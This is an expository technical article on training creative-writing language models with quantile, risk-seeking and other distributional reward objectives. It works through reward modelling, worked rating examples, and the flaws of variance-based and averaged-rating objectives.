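# Quantile, risk-seeking and distributional objectives for training creative text generators

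## What does it mean to optimize something other than the average rating?

Developers train a language model to write well by collecting human judgments of sample texts and then adjusting the model until its texts score higher on average. Most of the methods come from work on chatbots, but they also apply to short stories and poems. A developer could instead aim for something other than the average, for example a high rating from the most enthusiastic fifth of readers, or a few superb drafts among many ordinary ones.

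Optimizing something other than the average rating is attractive for creative work because tastes differ, so a story everyone finds acceptable may be nobody's favorite. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) adds that when annotators agree about as often as chance would predict, a majority vote mostly reflects which annotators happened to take part. But someone who asks for a story usually gets only one, and *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) argues for penalizing chatbot answers that divide users, because even occasional bad answers leave people dissatisfied.

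### From readers' judgments to a trained policy

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) breaks it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then gather human judgments and fit a reward model, a second model that scores texts. Finally, they use the scores to train the first model further. OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early and much-copied example, used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the last step.

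The judgments come in two forms. Readers can rate a text on a scale, often 1 to 5, or they can compare two texts written for the same prompt and pick the better one. Comparisons are the more common training data. Their usual treatment is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each text y, written for prompt x, a single hidden score r(x, y) and turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

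Here σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), a curve that rises from 0 to 1. Two texts with equal scores each win half the time. A text that scores one point higher than another wins about 73% of comparisons, and one that scores two points higher wins about 88%. The predictions depend only on the gap between scores, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change them.

The reward model is normally a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, the score r. For each comparison, training reduces the loss −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)), where y_c is the text the reader chose and y_r the one the reader rejected. The loss falls as the chosen text's score rises relative to the rejected text's. With ratings instead of comparisons, developers can fit the scores by least squares, and the model learns the average rating across readers. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional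 Preference Learning*, proved that scores fitted to comparisons can rank texts differently from the average rating when readers differ, so "average" is only shorthand for what those models learn.

In the last step the text generator becomes a policy, written π: for a prompt x, it assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible text y. Training samples some texts from the policy and scores them with the reward model. It then makes each sampled text more or less likely according to a signed weight, the advantage, which in the simplest case is positive for texts that beat some baseline score and negative for the rest. The whole procedure pursues this objective:

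maximize E[r(x, y)] − κ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the expected score, averaged over prompts and over texts drawn from the policy. The second is the KL penalty. π₀ is the policy before this step began, and KL(π ‖ π₀) is the average of log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] over the new policy's texts, which grows as the new policy gives more probability to texts that the old one would rarely have produced. The weight κ (many papers write β) sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from π₀. Developers need the penalty because the reward model only approximates readers' judgments, and a policy trained to maximize its scores without restraint can, as Dorka notes, produce gibberish that scores well.

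RLHF is now one of several training stages. For mathematics and code, developers also use rewards from automatic checks of the answer. A short story has no answer to check, and training outside checkable domains still depends on a learned reward, as Wang, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Diffusion Reward Models*.

### Quantiles, tails and attitudes to risk

Suppose ten ratings are 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 5 and 5, and let X be one of them picked uniformly at random. The mean is 3.0. The variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is 1.2, and its square root, the standard deviation SD(X), is about 1.1.

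A quantile is the value below which a given share of the distribution lies. Formally, the τ quantile, Q(τ), is the smallest value t for which P(X ≤ t) is at least τ. For these ratings, the 0.5 quantile (the median) is 3 and the 0.9 quantile is 5.

The upper-tail mean is the average of the highest share α of the distribution:

T_α(X) = E[X given that X ≥ Q(1 − α)]

That formula holds when X varies continuously. If several ratings tie at the cut-off, we count just enough of them to make up the share α. The top 20% of the ten ratings average 5, and the top 50% average 3.8. At α = 1, the upper-tail mean equals the ordinary mean. Unlike a single quantile, the upper-tail mean depends on how high the ratings above the cut-off are. If the two best ratings rose, the mean of the top 20% would rise too, but the 0.8 quantile would stay at 3.

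Far more of the literature on language models concerns the lower-tail mean, −T_α(−X), than the upper-tail mean. In finance, the lower-tail mean is called conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), and the quantile at the cut-off is called value-at-risk. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, define both on rewards, so the worst texts are in the lower tail. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) instead gives more harmful texts higher scores, so "the upper tail" can refer to the best or the worst texts, depending on the paper. Below, higher values are always better.

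An objective is risk-averse if it gives extra weight to the low end of the rating distribution, as low quantiles and lower-tail means do. It is risk-seeking if it gives extra weight to the high end, as high quantiles and upper-tail means do. Maximizing the mean rating, E[X], is risk-neutral. A variance-adjusted score, E[X] + c · SD(X), is risk-seeking for positive c and risk-averse for negative c, although ratings far below the mean raise the standard deviation as much as ratings equally far above it.

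Economists usually express the same attitudes by applying a curved function to X before averaging. Dorka maximizes E[−e^(−λX)] with λ > 0. This function flattens as X rises, so losing a point at the bottom of the scale lowers the objective more than gaining a point at the top raises it. A text that half its readers love and half hate therefore scores below one that everyone finds middling, even when the two means are equal. A function that steepens as X rises, such as e^(λX), reverses the preference.

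### One text and many readers, one policy and many texts

All these definitions assume a given distribution, and there are two possible ones when training a writing model. Here u(y, z) denotes the rating that reader z gives to text y.

The reader distribution is the spread of ratings that different readers give the same text. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured it directly for open-ended prompts, most often requests for creative content. They collected 25 ratings on a 1-to-5 scale for each of 15 responses to 50 prompts, 18,750 ratings in all. The shape of the distribution varied widely between responses. Siththaranjan and colleagues use z more broadly, for anything that affects a judgment but is missing from the reward model's input. In their main experiment, z is whether annotators were told to judge helpfulness or harmlessness.

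The output distribution is the distribution of scores across the texts that a fixed policy generates for a fixed prompt, with each text given one score. Liu and colleagues use this distribution. They sample many responses to a prompt, subtract each response's share of the KL penalty from its score, and maximize the mean of the worst fraction α of the results.

Two imaginary policies show how far apart the two can be. Give both the prompt "Write a story about a lighthouse keeper."

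Policy A produces the same story every time, and readers disagree about it. Of every ten readers, two rate it 5, four rate it 3 and four rate it 2. Policy B produces a different story each time, and readers all give the same rating to any one story. Of every ten stories, two get a 5, four get a 3 and four get a 2.

With α = 20%, "optimize the upper tail" could mean either of these:

- Over readers: find the upper-tail mean of each text's ratings, then average over texts, E_y[T_α over z of u(y, z)].
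- Over outputs: find the average rating of each text, then take the upper-tail mean over texts, T_α over y of E_z[u(y, z)].

| | Average rating | Upper tail over readers | Upper tail over outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A (one divisive story) | 3.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Policy B (stories of uneven quality) | 3.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |

Both policies have the same average rating, whether we average over readers or texts first, so optimizing the mean doesn't require choosing an order. If we optimize a tail of the ratings instead, the order changes the result, and here it reverses the ranking of the policies. Pooling all the ratings would not distinguish the policies either, because both receive 20% fives, 40% threes and 40% twos.

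A and B are equally good for a random reader who receives a single draft. If an editor requests five drafts, B has about a 67% chance of producing at least one that everybody loves, while A produces the same story five times. A magazine that knows its subscribers' tastes can send A's story to the fifth who will love it, but that knowledge doesn't help with B. It therefore makes sense to optimize the upper tail over readers when texts can be matched to readers who will love them, and the upper tail over outputs when somebody chooses among drafts.

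Published work uses "risk-averse" for objectives that concern differences among readers and for objectives that concern differences among outputs. Siththaranjan and colleagues use it for ranking responses by a low quantile of each response's predicted ratings, while Liu and colleagues use it for improving the worst of a policy's responses. Both teams work on chat safety, but the first method penalizes controversial answers and the second penalizes unreliable policies. Wang and colleagues separate the two, with a "response axis" for drawing more candidate texts and a "reward axis" for drawing more predicted scores of a single text. Reward models that predict quantiles of a text's ratings deal with differences among readers, and risk-seeking policy gradients, which give extra training weight to a policy's best samples, deal with differences among outputs.

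Scoring a model's outputs gives a distribution of scores, and a wide spread of scores is different from a wide variety of texts. Fifty stories could each have an average rating of 3.4 and otherwise have nothing in common. Jiang and colleagues sampled 50 responses per prompt from each of 25 models and measured how similar the responses were in meaning, which is separate from how much their quality varied.

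### Disagreement among readers and errors of the reward model

A reward model can predict a spread of scores because readers disagree or because it has seen too little relevant data. Uncertainty from too little data is called model uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty in the technical literature. Reader disagreement is a form of aleatoric uncertainty, the variation that more data does not remove. Siththaranjan and colleagues draw this distinction for their own method, noting that even with unlimited data, the distribution it predicts need not shrink to a point, because readers would still disagree.

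Model uncertainty and reader disagreement are usually estimated separately. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) computes model uncertainty as the variance among the estimates of an ensemble, several networks that estimate the same quantity, and reader disagreement as the spread among several human ratings of the same item. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (2024) replaces the repeated human ratings with a model that predicts a distribution of scores, and also estimates model uncertainty from disagreement within an ensemble. Both estimates are imperfect. For example, a person may rate the same poem 3 today and 4 next week, and one rating per reader is not enough to distinguish that inconsistency from a lasting difference in taste.

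A risk-seeking objective goes wrong if it treats disagreement among reward models as disagreement among readers. If five readers score a poem 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, one of them loved it. If five reward models give those scores to an experimental poem unlike anything in the training data, the 5 is only one model's prediction, and there may be no reader who would love the poem. Training a policy to seek such top scores will push it toward texts on which the reward models are least reliable.

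A standard reward model does not help distinguish these cases. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models fitted to comparisons, and those fitted to ratings by least squares, give similar scores to responses that split annotators and responses that annotators agree on. Adding error bars to a Bradley-Terry score does not fix this. *RewardUQ* (2026) explains that the Bradley-Terry model assumes one fixed reward per text and treats every disagreement as noise in the comparison label, so the only uncertainty left in the score is the model's uncertainty about that reward. A wide error bar is a reason to collect more ratings, but it does not show that some readers love the text.

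## Which story wins under each objective?

A developer who wants to train on the spread of readers' ratings must first reduce it to one number per text, because training weights each sampled text by a single score. Different reductions pick different winners. Suppose ten readers rate three stories from 1 to 10:

- Story A gets one 6, eight 7s and one 8.
- Story B gets 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 9, 9, 10, 10 and 10.
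- Story C gets four 5s, four 6s and two 10s.

All ten readers find story A decent. Five admire B and five dislike it. Two like C, and the other eight are lukewarm about it. We assume for now that the developer knows all thirty ratings exactly, although in training a reward model would have to predict them. In the table, u is a reader's rating, and E and SD are the mean and standard deviation across the ten readers.

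| Objective | Formula | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | E[u] | 7.0 | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| 0.8 quantile | eighth-lowest rating | 7 | 10 | 6 |
| 0.9 quantile | ninth-lowest rating | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| Upper-tail mean, top 20% | average of the two highest ratings | 7.5 | 10 | 10 |
| Delight probability, threshold 9 | share of readers with u ≥ 9 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Variance-adjusted score, c = 0.5 | E[u] + c · SD(u) | 7.22 | 7.93 | 7.33 |
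| Exponential utility, λ = 0.5 | (1/λ) log E[e^(λu)] | 7.05 | 8.34 | 7.50 |

Story A wins only on the mean. B has the lowest mean of the three but ranks first under every other objective, alone or tied with C.

A little risk-seeking is enough to make B win. With a variance-adjusted score, B overtakes A once c passes about 0.27. With the upper-tail mean, B beats A even when the tail is the top 80% of ratings, because leaving out B's two 2s raises its average to 7.25, against 7.125 for A.

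For exponential utility, taking the logarithm and dividing by λ returns the average of e^(λu) to the original scale, so a story that everyone rates 7 scores 7. At λ = 0.5, a 10 contributes about 55 times as much to the average as a 2. For small λ, the result is close to E[u] + (λ/2) · Var(u), the mean plus a small bonus for variance. A therefore stays ahead until B passes it at a λ of about 0.14. C passes A at about 0.30. The risk-averse utility that Dorka applies to chat answers reverses the sign of λ. On the same scale and with the same magnitude of λ, it gives A 6.95, C 5.83 and B 3.99. This is the same order as ranking by the mean, but the gaps are much wider.

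### Quantiles and delight thresholds

C moves from last place at the 0.8 quantile to a tie for first at the 0.9 quantile. The 0.8 quantile is only its eighth-lowest rating, a 6, and the 0.9 quantile is only its ninth-lowest, a 10. If C's eight lukewarm readers had all given it a 1, its 0.9 quantile would still be 10.

*Ordinal Utility Models of Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Manski, 1986) calls one gamble riskier than another if it is more likely to fall below any threshold under some crossing point and more likely to exceed any threshold over it. The paper proves that someone who maximizes a higher quantile is always at least as willing to take the riskier gamble. If we treat stories as gambles and readers' ratings as the possible outcomes, B and C are both riskier than A, so raising the quantile never hurts them against A. With ten ratings per story, the ranking changes only at certain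 quantiles: it is A, C, B up to 0.5, then B, A, C up to 0.8, and above 0.8 B and C tie ahead of A.

When a distribution has gaps, the value of a quantile can depend on how it is defined. *Optimizing Quantiles in Preference-based Markov Decision Processes* (2016) distinguishes lower and upper quantiles. C's 0.8 quantile is 6 by the lower definition, which the table uses, and 10 by the upper one. Software that interpolates between neighboring ratings returns a value between the two. A developer who trains on a quantile of a small panel's ratings should check which definition the code uses.

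Manski himself criticizes quantiles for producing too many ties. He proposes ranking several quantiles by priority and using each to break the ties left by those before it. B and C tie at 10 on the 0.9 quantile, and the 0.8 quantile then puts B ahead, 10 to 6. Ties would be even more common on the shorter scales that researchers often use for stories. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) describes one study in which crowd workers rated 1,056 generated stories on six criteria, each on a 5-point scale, so a quantile of the ratings could take only five values.

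An overall quantile also can't generally be computed from the quantiles of subgroups. *A Smoothed GMM for Dynamic Quantile Preferences Estimation* (2026) lists the law of iterated expectations, which lets us compute an overall mean from subgroup means, among the properties quantiles lack. B's 0.8 quantile is 10 among its admirers and 3 among its detractors. These average 6.5, but the 0.8 quantile of all ten readers is 10. A magazine that surveys subscribers and non-subscribers separately would need to keep the individual ratings to compute the overall quantile.

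The delight probability doesn't have this problem, since it is the average of a yes-or-no answer. All five of B's admirers rate it 9 or more and none of its detractors do, so the overall share is 0.5. However, this objective gives no credit for near misses. If all ten readers gave A an 8, its delight probability would still be 0, and it would lose to C, even though C's mean would be 1.6 points lower. With the original ratings, lowering the threshold to 7 would give A 0.9, B 0.5 and C 0.2. Before choosing this objective, a developer needs a reason to believe that something important happens at the threshold, such as a reader recommending the story to a friend.

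The upper-tail mean is less abrupt because it averages everything above its cut-off. *Deep Symbolic Regression* (Petersen, Mundhenk and colleagues, 2019) used it over outputs rather than readers to train a model that searches for mathematical formulas. Applied to the top 20% of readers, it still ties B and C. Widening the tail to the top half breaks the tie, with B scoring 9.6, C 7.6 and A 7.2.

### When a variance bonus rewards being disliked

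If B's five low ratings were all 4, four readers would like the story more and none would like it less. The mean would rise from 6.2 to 6.8, but the standard deviation would fall from 3.46 to 2.82, so the mean plus two standard deviations would fall from 13.12 to 12.44. Both scores exceed the highest possible rating, which also suggests that the objective is flawed. Training a policy on this score would favor the original version, even though readers like it less.

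To see why, nudge one reader's rating uᵢ up by a small amount ε. With n readers, the score changes by about

(ε/n) · [1 + c · (uᵢ − E[u]) / SD(u)]

The 1 in the brackets comes from the mean, and the rest comes from the standard deviation. The bracketed expression is negative when uᵢ is more than SD(u)/c below the mean. For B with c = 2, that cut-off is 4.47, and all five detractors are below it.

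A smaller bonus makes the failure rarer but does not remove it. At c = 0.5, the same improvement raises B's score from 7.93 to 8.21, as it should. But a story that all ten readers rate 8 scores 8.0, and if one reader's rating drops to 2, the mean falls to 7.4, the standard deviation rises from 0 to 1.8, and the score goes up to 8.3. If all readers start at the same rating and a share p of them lower it by the same amount, the score rises whenever c is greater than √(p/(1 − p)). For any positive c, a small enough minority meets this condition. At c = 0.5, any minority under 20% does.

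Mean-variance analysis, a standard method for choosing investments, has the same defect, although it subtracts a penalty for variance instead of adding a bonus. *Strictly monotone mean-variance preferences with applications to portfolio selection* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two investments that each have four equally likely payoffs. One pays 1, 2, 3 or 4, and the other pays 1, 2, 3 or 5 in the same circumstances. The second never pays less, but its mean minus its variance is 0.56, against 1.25 for the first. A variance penalty can lower the score when a payoff far above the mean rises, just as a variance bonus can raise it when a rating far below the mean falls.

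Wang, Chen and colleagues set out to improve an earlier fix that caps high payoffs before computing the score. In their example, a cap of 2.5 gives the two investments the same score, although one is plainly better. Their own version always scores the better one higher. For a variance bonus, the corresponding fix would raise every rating below some floor to that floor. Hostile readers could then no longer raise a story's score, but the score would be the same whether they mildly disliked the story or hated it.

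The mean and standard deviation may be too little information to choose between stories. *Mean-Variance and Expected Utility* (Johnstone and Lindley, 2013) discusses a paradox due to the insurance theorist Karl Borch. One lottery ticket pays 25 or −5 with equal probability, and another pays 45 or −5. Their means are 10 and 20, and their variances are 225 and 625. Nobody should be indifferent between these tickets, because the second has the same worst outcome and a larger prize. Yet an investor might claim to be indifferent between any two gambles with those means and variances, on the grounds that the higher mean makes up for the higher variance. A variance bonus with c = 1 has a similar problem. A story that half its readers rate 10 and half rate 2 scores 6 + 4 = 10. If the second half rate it 8 instead, it still scores 10, now as 9 + 1.

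Borch concluded that mean-variance preferences could not exist. Johnstone and Lindley think that goes too far, and describe Baron's proof that these preferences are consistent with expected utility when the utility function is quadratic. Applying a quadratic utility to reader ratings also gives a safer variance bonus. The average squared rating equals E[u]² + Var(u), so it rewards spread, but raising a positive rating never lowers it. Under this objective, B wins narrowly with 50.4, against 49.2 for A and 44.4 for C.

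Squaring works because it is an increasing function on this scale, an instance of a general theorem about stochastic dominance. One distribution stochastically dominates another if at least as large a share of it lies above every threshold, and a larger share lies above at least one. Raising some readers' ratings without lowering any always produces a dominating distribution. *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance* (Manski and Tetenov, 2023) gives two equivalent tests: the dominating distribution has at least as high a mean after any increasing function is applied to the ratings, and at least as high a value at every quantile. Each test shows that one of the remaining objectives never scores the dominating distribution lower.

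- **Exponential utility:** for λ > 0, e^(λu) increases with u, so its average cannot fall when ratings rise. Taking the logarithm and dividing by λ preserve the order.
- **Upper-tail mean:** this is the average of all the quantiles from 1 − α to 1, or T_α = (1/α) ∫ Q(τ) dτ over that range. None of those quantiles can fall, so neither can their average.

Means, single quantiles and delight probabilities also pass this test. Passing means only that an objective never rewards a story for being disliked; it may still offer little or no reward for making the story less disliked. For example, if all of B's detractors raise their ratings to 4, its exponential utility rises only from 8.34 to 8.39 and its top-20% mean stays at 10.

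### Does a 1-to-10 rating support this arithmetic?

Averaging ratings treats the step from 5 to 6 as equal to the step from 9 to 10, but readers were never asked whether those steps are equal. Ratings are ordinal data, meaning that the categories have an order but no known spacing. *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (Syiem and Velloso, 2026) points out that we could replace the labels 1 to 5 with 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41 without losing any information.

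Which of the three stories has the highest mean depends on the numbers used to label the ratings. If 9 is relabeled as 12 and 10 as 15, with 1 to 8 unchanged, A's mean stays at 7.0, B's rises to 8.3 and C's rises to 7.4, which reverses the original order. An objective is therefore risk-neutral only relative to a scale. A developer who thinks the jump from a good story to an unforgettable one is worth several ordinary steps can pick B and still be maximizing the average value to readers. Exponential utility is a relabeling of this kind that replaces each label u with e^(λu).

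People have disputed how seriously to take the objection for nearly a century. Syiem and Velloso report that some statisticians defend averages when each score combines answers to many related questions. Treating the answer to a single question, such as "rate this story from 1 to 10", as a measurement has much less support. Text generation researchers mostly do it anyway. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022) cites a survey in which 31 of 38 papers that used such scales treated the steps as equal in size, and only one of them justified doing so.

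Syiem and Velloso recommend ordinal regression, which models the probability of each category without assuming equal steps between categories. This is a better way to analyze ratings, but it doesn't determine which story has the higher mean. *Robust Ranking of Happiness Outcomes* (2019) reviews the same argument in research on life satisfaction, where changing the scale can overturn conclusions drawn from averages. Comparisons of means under ordinal models have a similar problem there.

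Quantiles and delight probabilities avoid the spacing problem. Manski proves that relabeling the categories without changing their order doesn't change how these objectives rank options, provided the delight threshold moves with the labels. This guarantee, which upper-tail means and variance-adjusted scores lack, is the strongest argument for the two cruder objectives. Asking yes-or-no questions also avoids the problem. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* describes an experiment in which ten creative writers applied 14 yes-or-no tests to 48 stories.

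A second problem for every objective in the table is that one reader's 10 may be another's 7. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that a shared scale makes ratings comparable only if readers also agree on what the best and worst possible texts are. Translators can be shown a correct and an incorrect translation as anchors, but there is no agreed best story. If anything, the problem affects high quantiles more than the mean. Suppose one of C's two fans gives every story a 10 and liked C no more than a typical reader likes a story they rate 6. Changing that 10 to a 6 lowers C's mean from 6.4 to 6.0, its top-20% mean from 10 to 8, and its 0.9 quantile from 10 to 6.

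Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also tested average ratings in practice, by having annotators judge stories by people and by four sizes of GPT-3, an older OpenAI language model. The researchers expected five preferences, mostly for larger models over smaller ones. Average ratings on a 5-point scale recovered two of them. All five were recovered when annotators saw text from two systems and then said how likely they were to prefer one to the other. This is evidence against averages only to the extent that the researchers' expectations were right, since the true preferences aren't independently known. But the average ratings also put the largest model significantly above human writers, which the researchers consider probably wrong.

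### Fairness to readers who dislike a story

Under the mean, every reader has the same influence, and one more point from anyone adds 0.1 to a story's score. Under the top-20% mean, eight of the ten readers have no influence unless their ratings rise enough to enter the top two. Exponential utility falls in between, but closer to the top-20% mean. For small rating changes to B at λ = 0.5, each reader who gave a 10 has about 23% of the total influence, while the five detractors together have about 3%.

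Economists face the same choice when they compare public policies that help some people more than others. Utilitarians rank policies by mean welfare. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) traces the large modern literature on this approach to the economist John Harsanyi's work of 1955. Manski and Mullahy (2025), in *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?*, study the alternative of maximizing a quantile of welfare across people. They note that social choice theorists call this "positional dictatorship" because whoever occupies the chosen position decides the outcome. In their framework, a lower quantile expresses a stronger aversion to inequality. The extreme case is the philosopher John Rawls's rule of judging a society by its worst-off member, which would rank the stories A, C, B, with scores of 6, 5 and 2. By the same reasoning, a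 developer who maximizes the 0.9 quantile accepts inequality among readers to benefit those near the top.

There is a good case for the mean when readers cannot choose what they receive. A reader who is equally likely to have any of the ten readers' tastes would expect to rate A at 7.0 and B at 6.2. The mean also counts every reader's displeasure. This argument assumes that ratings measure how much people gain or lose, which the ordinal objection disputes. Manski and Mullahy record a related complaint, that a few people with extreme utilities may have too much influence on a mean. For example, C's two fans raise its mean from 5.5 to 6.4, above B's 6.2, even though B has more than twice as many enthusiastic readers.

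The case for the mean is weaker for fiction than for medical treatment or public policy, because a reader who dislikes a story can usually stop reading. A low rating may then mean a few wasted minutes, while a 10 may mean a story that someone remembers for years. Whether a risk-seeking objective treats readers unfairly also depends on whether the same readers dislike each story. If the same five people dislike everything that resembles B, a policy trained to produce such stories will never serve them, but if different people dislike each story, everyone gets some favorites. Each story's ten ratings could be the same in both cases, so a developer can tell the cases apart only by recording who gave each rating.

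## How can a reward model predict the whole spread of ratings?

Nobody has rated the many thousands of new texts that a policy produces during training, so a distributional reward model has to predict the spread of ratings from the text. Such a model can learn from comparisons between texts, but comparisons alone don't determine both a mean and a variance, so *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) adds coarse absolute labels. Ratings on a scale are simpler to learn from because each one shows where a reader placed a text.

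### Predicting a histogram

On a 1-to-10 scale, the reader distribution is ten probabilities, one for each rating. If a model predicts all ten, we can compute the mean, any quantile, the upper-tail mean and the delight probability.

Researchers who study photographs were predicting the whole spread of ratings well before RLHF became common. In *NIMA*, Talebi and Milanfar (2017) trained a network to predict how people would rate a photo's beauty. Their main dataset, AVA, contains about 255,000 photos from online contests, and about 200 amateur photographers rated each photo from 1 to 10. They replaced the last layer of a network trained to recognize objects with ten outputs, one for each rating, and converted these to probabilities that add up to 1. A month earlier, *Predicting Aesthetic Score Distribution through Cumulative Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2017) had claimed to be the first work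 to predict AVA's rating distributions with a deep network.

The usual loss for predicting categories, cross-entropy, depends only on the probability a model gives to the ratings that people chose. Suppose one model predicts 9s where story C has its two 10s, and another predicts 1s. Cross-entropy penalizes both models equally, although the first is nearly right. Talebi and Milanfar instead used the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to turn one histogram into the other, where work is the share of ratings moved times the distance moved. Moving 20% of the ratings from 9 to 10 costs 0.2, and moving them from 1 to 10 costs 1.8. For ordered categories, the distance has a simple formula:

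EMD = Σₖ |F(k) − F̂(k)|

F(k) is the share of readers who gave a rating of k or less, and F̂(k) is the model's prediction of that share. In training, Talebi and Milanfar squared the differences between F(k) and F̂(k), averaged them over the ten ratings and took the square root, which made optimization easier.

Their best AVA model predicted average ratings much better than their spread. Its predicted means had a correlation of 0.636 with the real ones, but for standard deviations the correlation was only 0.233. Noisy measurements are unlikely to explain the gap. With 200 ratings and a typical standard deviation of 1.4, the measured standard deviation has an error of only about 0.07, while the standard deviations of their four example AVA photos range from 1.04 to 2.15. The poor predictions of spread matter for risk-seeking objectives, which depend on it.

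Tests on text have had similar trouble. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, predicted how people rate online comments for offensiveness, hatefulness and toxicity. They tried several losses, including the earth mover's distance, but the choice had little effect on the correlation between predicted and observed variance, which was about 0.3 to 0.45. Noise explains more of the shortfall here, because most comments had only four or five ratings, too few to estimate the variance precisely.

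Zhang and Çöltekin also measured how far annotators split into opposing camps:

opposition index = 2 · min(P_low, P_high) · (1 − P_mid)

The three P's are the shares of low, high and middling ratings. If we count 1 to 4 as low and 7 to 10 as high, story B has the maximum index of 1, and A and C have 0. For comments with a true index near 1, the models predicted about 0.4. The researchers suggest that such comments were rare in training, that a few careless annotators can make a small panel look divided, and that some disagreement depends on the annotators' lives and politics, which the text does not show. A reward model with this weakness would underestimate how many readers admire a story like B.

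With few raters per text, there may be too little data to estimate ten separate probabilities. *ORCA* (2025), which scores answers to questions about audio recordings, fits several raters' 1-to-5 scores both with a separate probability for each rating and with a Beta distribution. Beta distributions are a family of smooth curves with two parameters, so neighboring ratings get related probabilities. A Beta curve can rise at both ends of the scale, which roughly fits story B, but it cannot represent C's cluster of 5s and 6s together with its two 10s.

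### Predicting quantiles

Quantile regression predicts chosen quantiles directly. It is convenient for scores that vary continuously, where a histogram would need arbitrary bins. For a quantile level τ and a prediction q, the loss on a rating u is:

- τ(u − q) if u is at or above q
- (1 − τ)(q − u) if u is below q

This is the pinball loss. At τ = 0.9, the loss is 0.9 for a prediction one point too low and 0.1 for a prediction one point too high. For story C, predicting 6 gives a loss of 0.1 for each of the four 5s, 0 for each of the four 6s and 3.6 for each of the two 10s, a total of 7.6. Predicting 10 gives a loss of 0.5 for each 5, 0.4 for each 6 and 0 for each 10, a total of 3.6. The better prediction is 10, which is C's 0.9 quantile.

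Between 6 and 10, raising the prediction by one point adds 0.1 to the loss for each of the eight lower ratings and subtracts 0.9 for each of the two higher ones, so the total falls by 1. In general, the loss stops falling once a share τ of the ratings lies at or below the prediction, which is why minimizing it finds the quantile. At τ = 0.8 the increases and decreases cancel, so every prediction from 6 to 10 has the same loss of 7.2, and training could settle on any of them.

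Fitting each quantile separately can produce contradictory predictions, such as a 0.8 quantile of 9 and a 0.9 quantile of 8 for the same story. This problem is called quantile crossing. Linear predictors are prone to it because two straight lines with different slopes must cross somewhere, though the crossing may fall outside the range of realistic texts.

The simplest remedy is to sort each text's predicted quantiles. Whatever rating the reader gives, swapping two crossed predictions lowers their combined pinball loss by the difference between the levels times the difference between the values. In the example, the loss falls by 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. A developer can also build the order into the model by predicting the lowest quantile and then adding steps that cannot be negative. A third option is to learn a single increasing function that covers all levels. *Distributional Process Reward Models*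 (2026) applies a related method, based on optimal transport, to solutions to math problems, and compares it with a baseline that fits 11 quantiles independently. Quantiles from histogram models can't cross, because a running total of probabilities never decreases. With any of these methods, the predicted tail can still be inaccurate.

### The Quantile Reward Model

Dorka applied quantile regression to chatbot answers. The Quantile Reward Model scores an answer in three steps:

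1. A Llama-3 language model with 8 billion parameters, already trained as a reward model on comparisons, converts the prompt and answer into a list of numbers, the features. This backbone stays frozen, so each example needs only one pass through it.
2. For each of 19 attributes, such as helpfulness, truthfulness or code readability, 19 linear regressions predict the quantiles from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. That makes 361 separate regressions. Each attribute has at most 60,000 training examples, with scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1.
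3. A small gating network reads only the prompt and gives each attribute a weight g_m, with the weights adding up to 1. The final quantiles are weighted averages of the attributes' quantiles, Q(τ) = Σₘ g_m · Q_m(τ).

The gating network learns from comparisons, using the Bradley-Terry loss on the mean of the final distribution. The regressions stay fixed during this stage.

On RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model scores the better of two answers higher, the Quantile Reward Model scored 91.2. ArmoRM, which has a similar design but predicts one number per attribute, scored 90.8. The quantile model did better on both chat categories and on reasoning but worse on safety, with 91.1 against 92.2. Dorka suspects that it handles conflicting annotations better, but no experiment tests this explanation separately. Wang and colleagues report six scores for a newer 8-billion-parameter version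 of the quantile model. It beats ArmoRM on three and scores lower on the other three, including the one based on people's preferences between chatbot answers. All these benchmarks use a single score per answer, so they don't test whether the predicted spread is right.

Dorka used the predicted spread in a reinforcement-learning experiment on chat prompts. One policy maximized the mean of the predicted distribution, and the other maximized a risk-averse exponential utility computed from the predicted quantiles. The risk-averse policy finished with a similar predicted mean and higher predicted values at the quantiles from 0.05 to 0.25. The same reward model supplied both the training signal and the final scores, so the experiment doesn't show that fewer people would dislike the answers. Dorka did not try a risk-seeking utility.

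### What happens to two camps of readers?

Dorka calls the final output a mixture distribution, but the formula averages quantile functions, which is a different operation. For example, if one distribution has all its ratings at 0 and another has all its ratings at 1, an equal mixture has half at 0 and half at 1. Averaging their quantile functions gives 0.5 at every level, so all the ratings are at 0.5 and the disagreement is lost.

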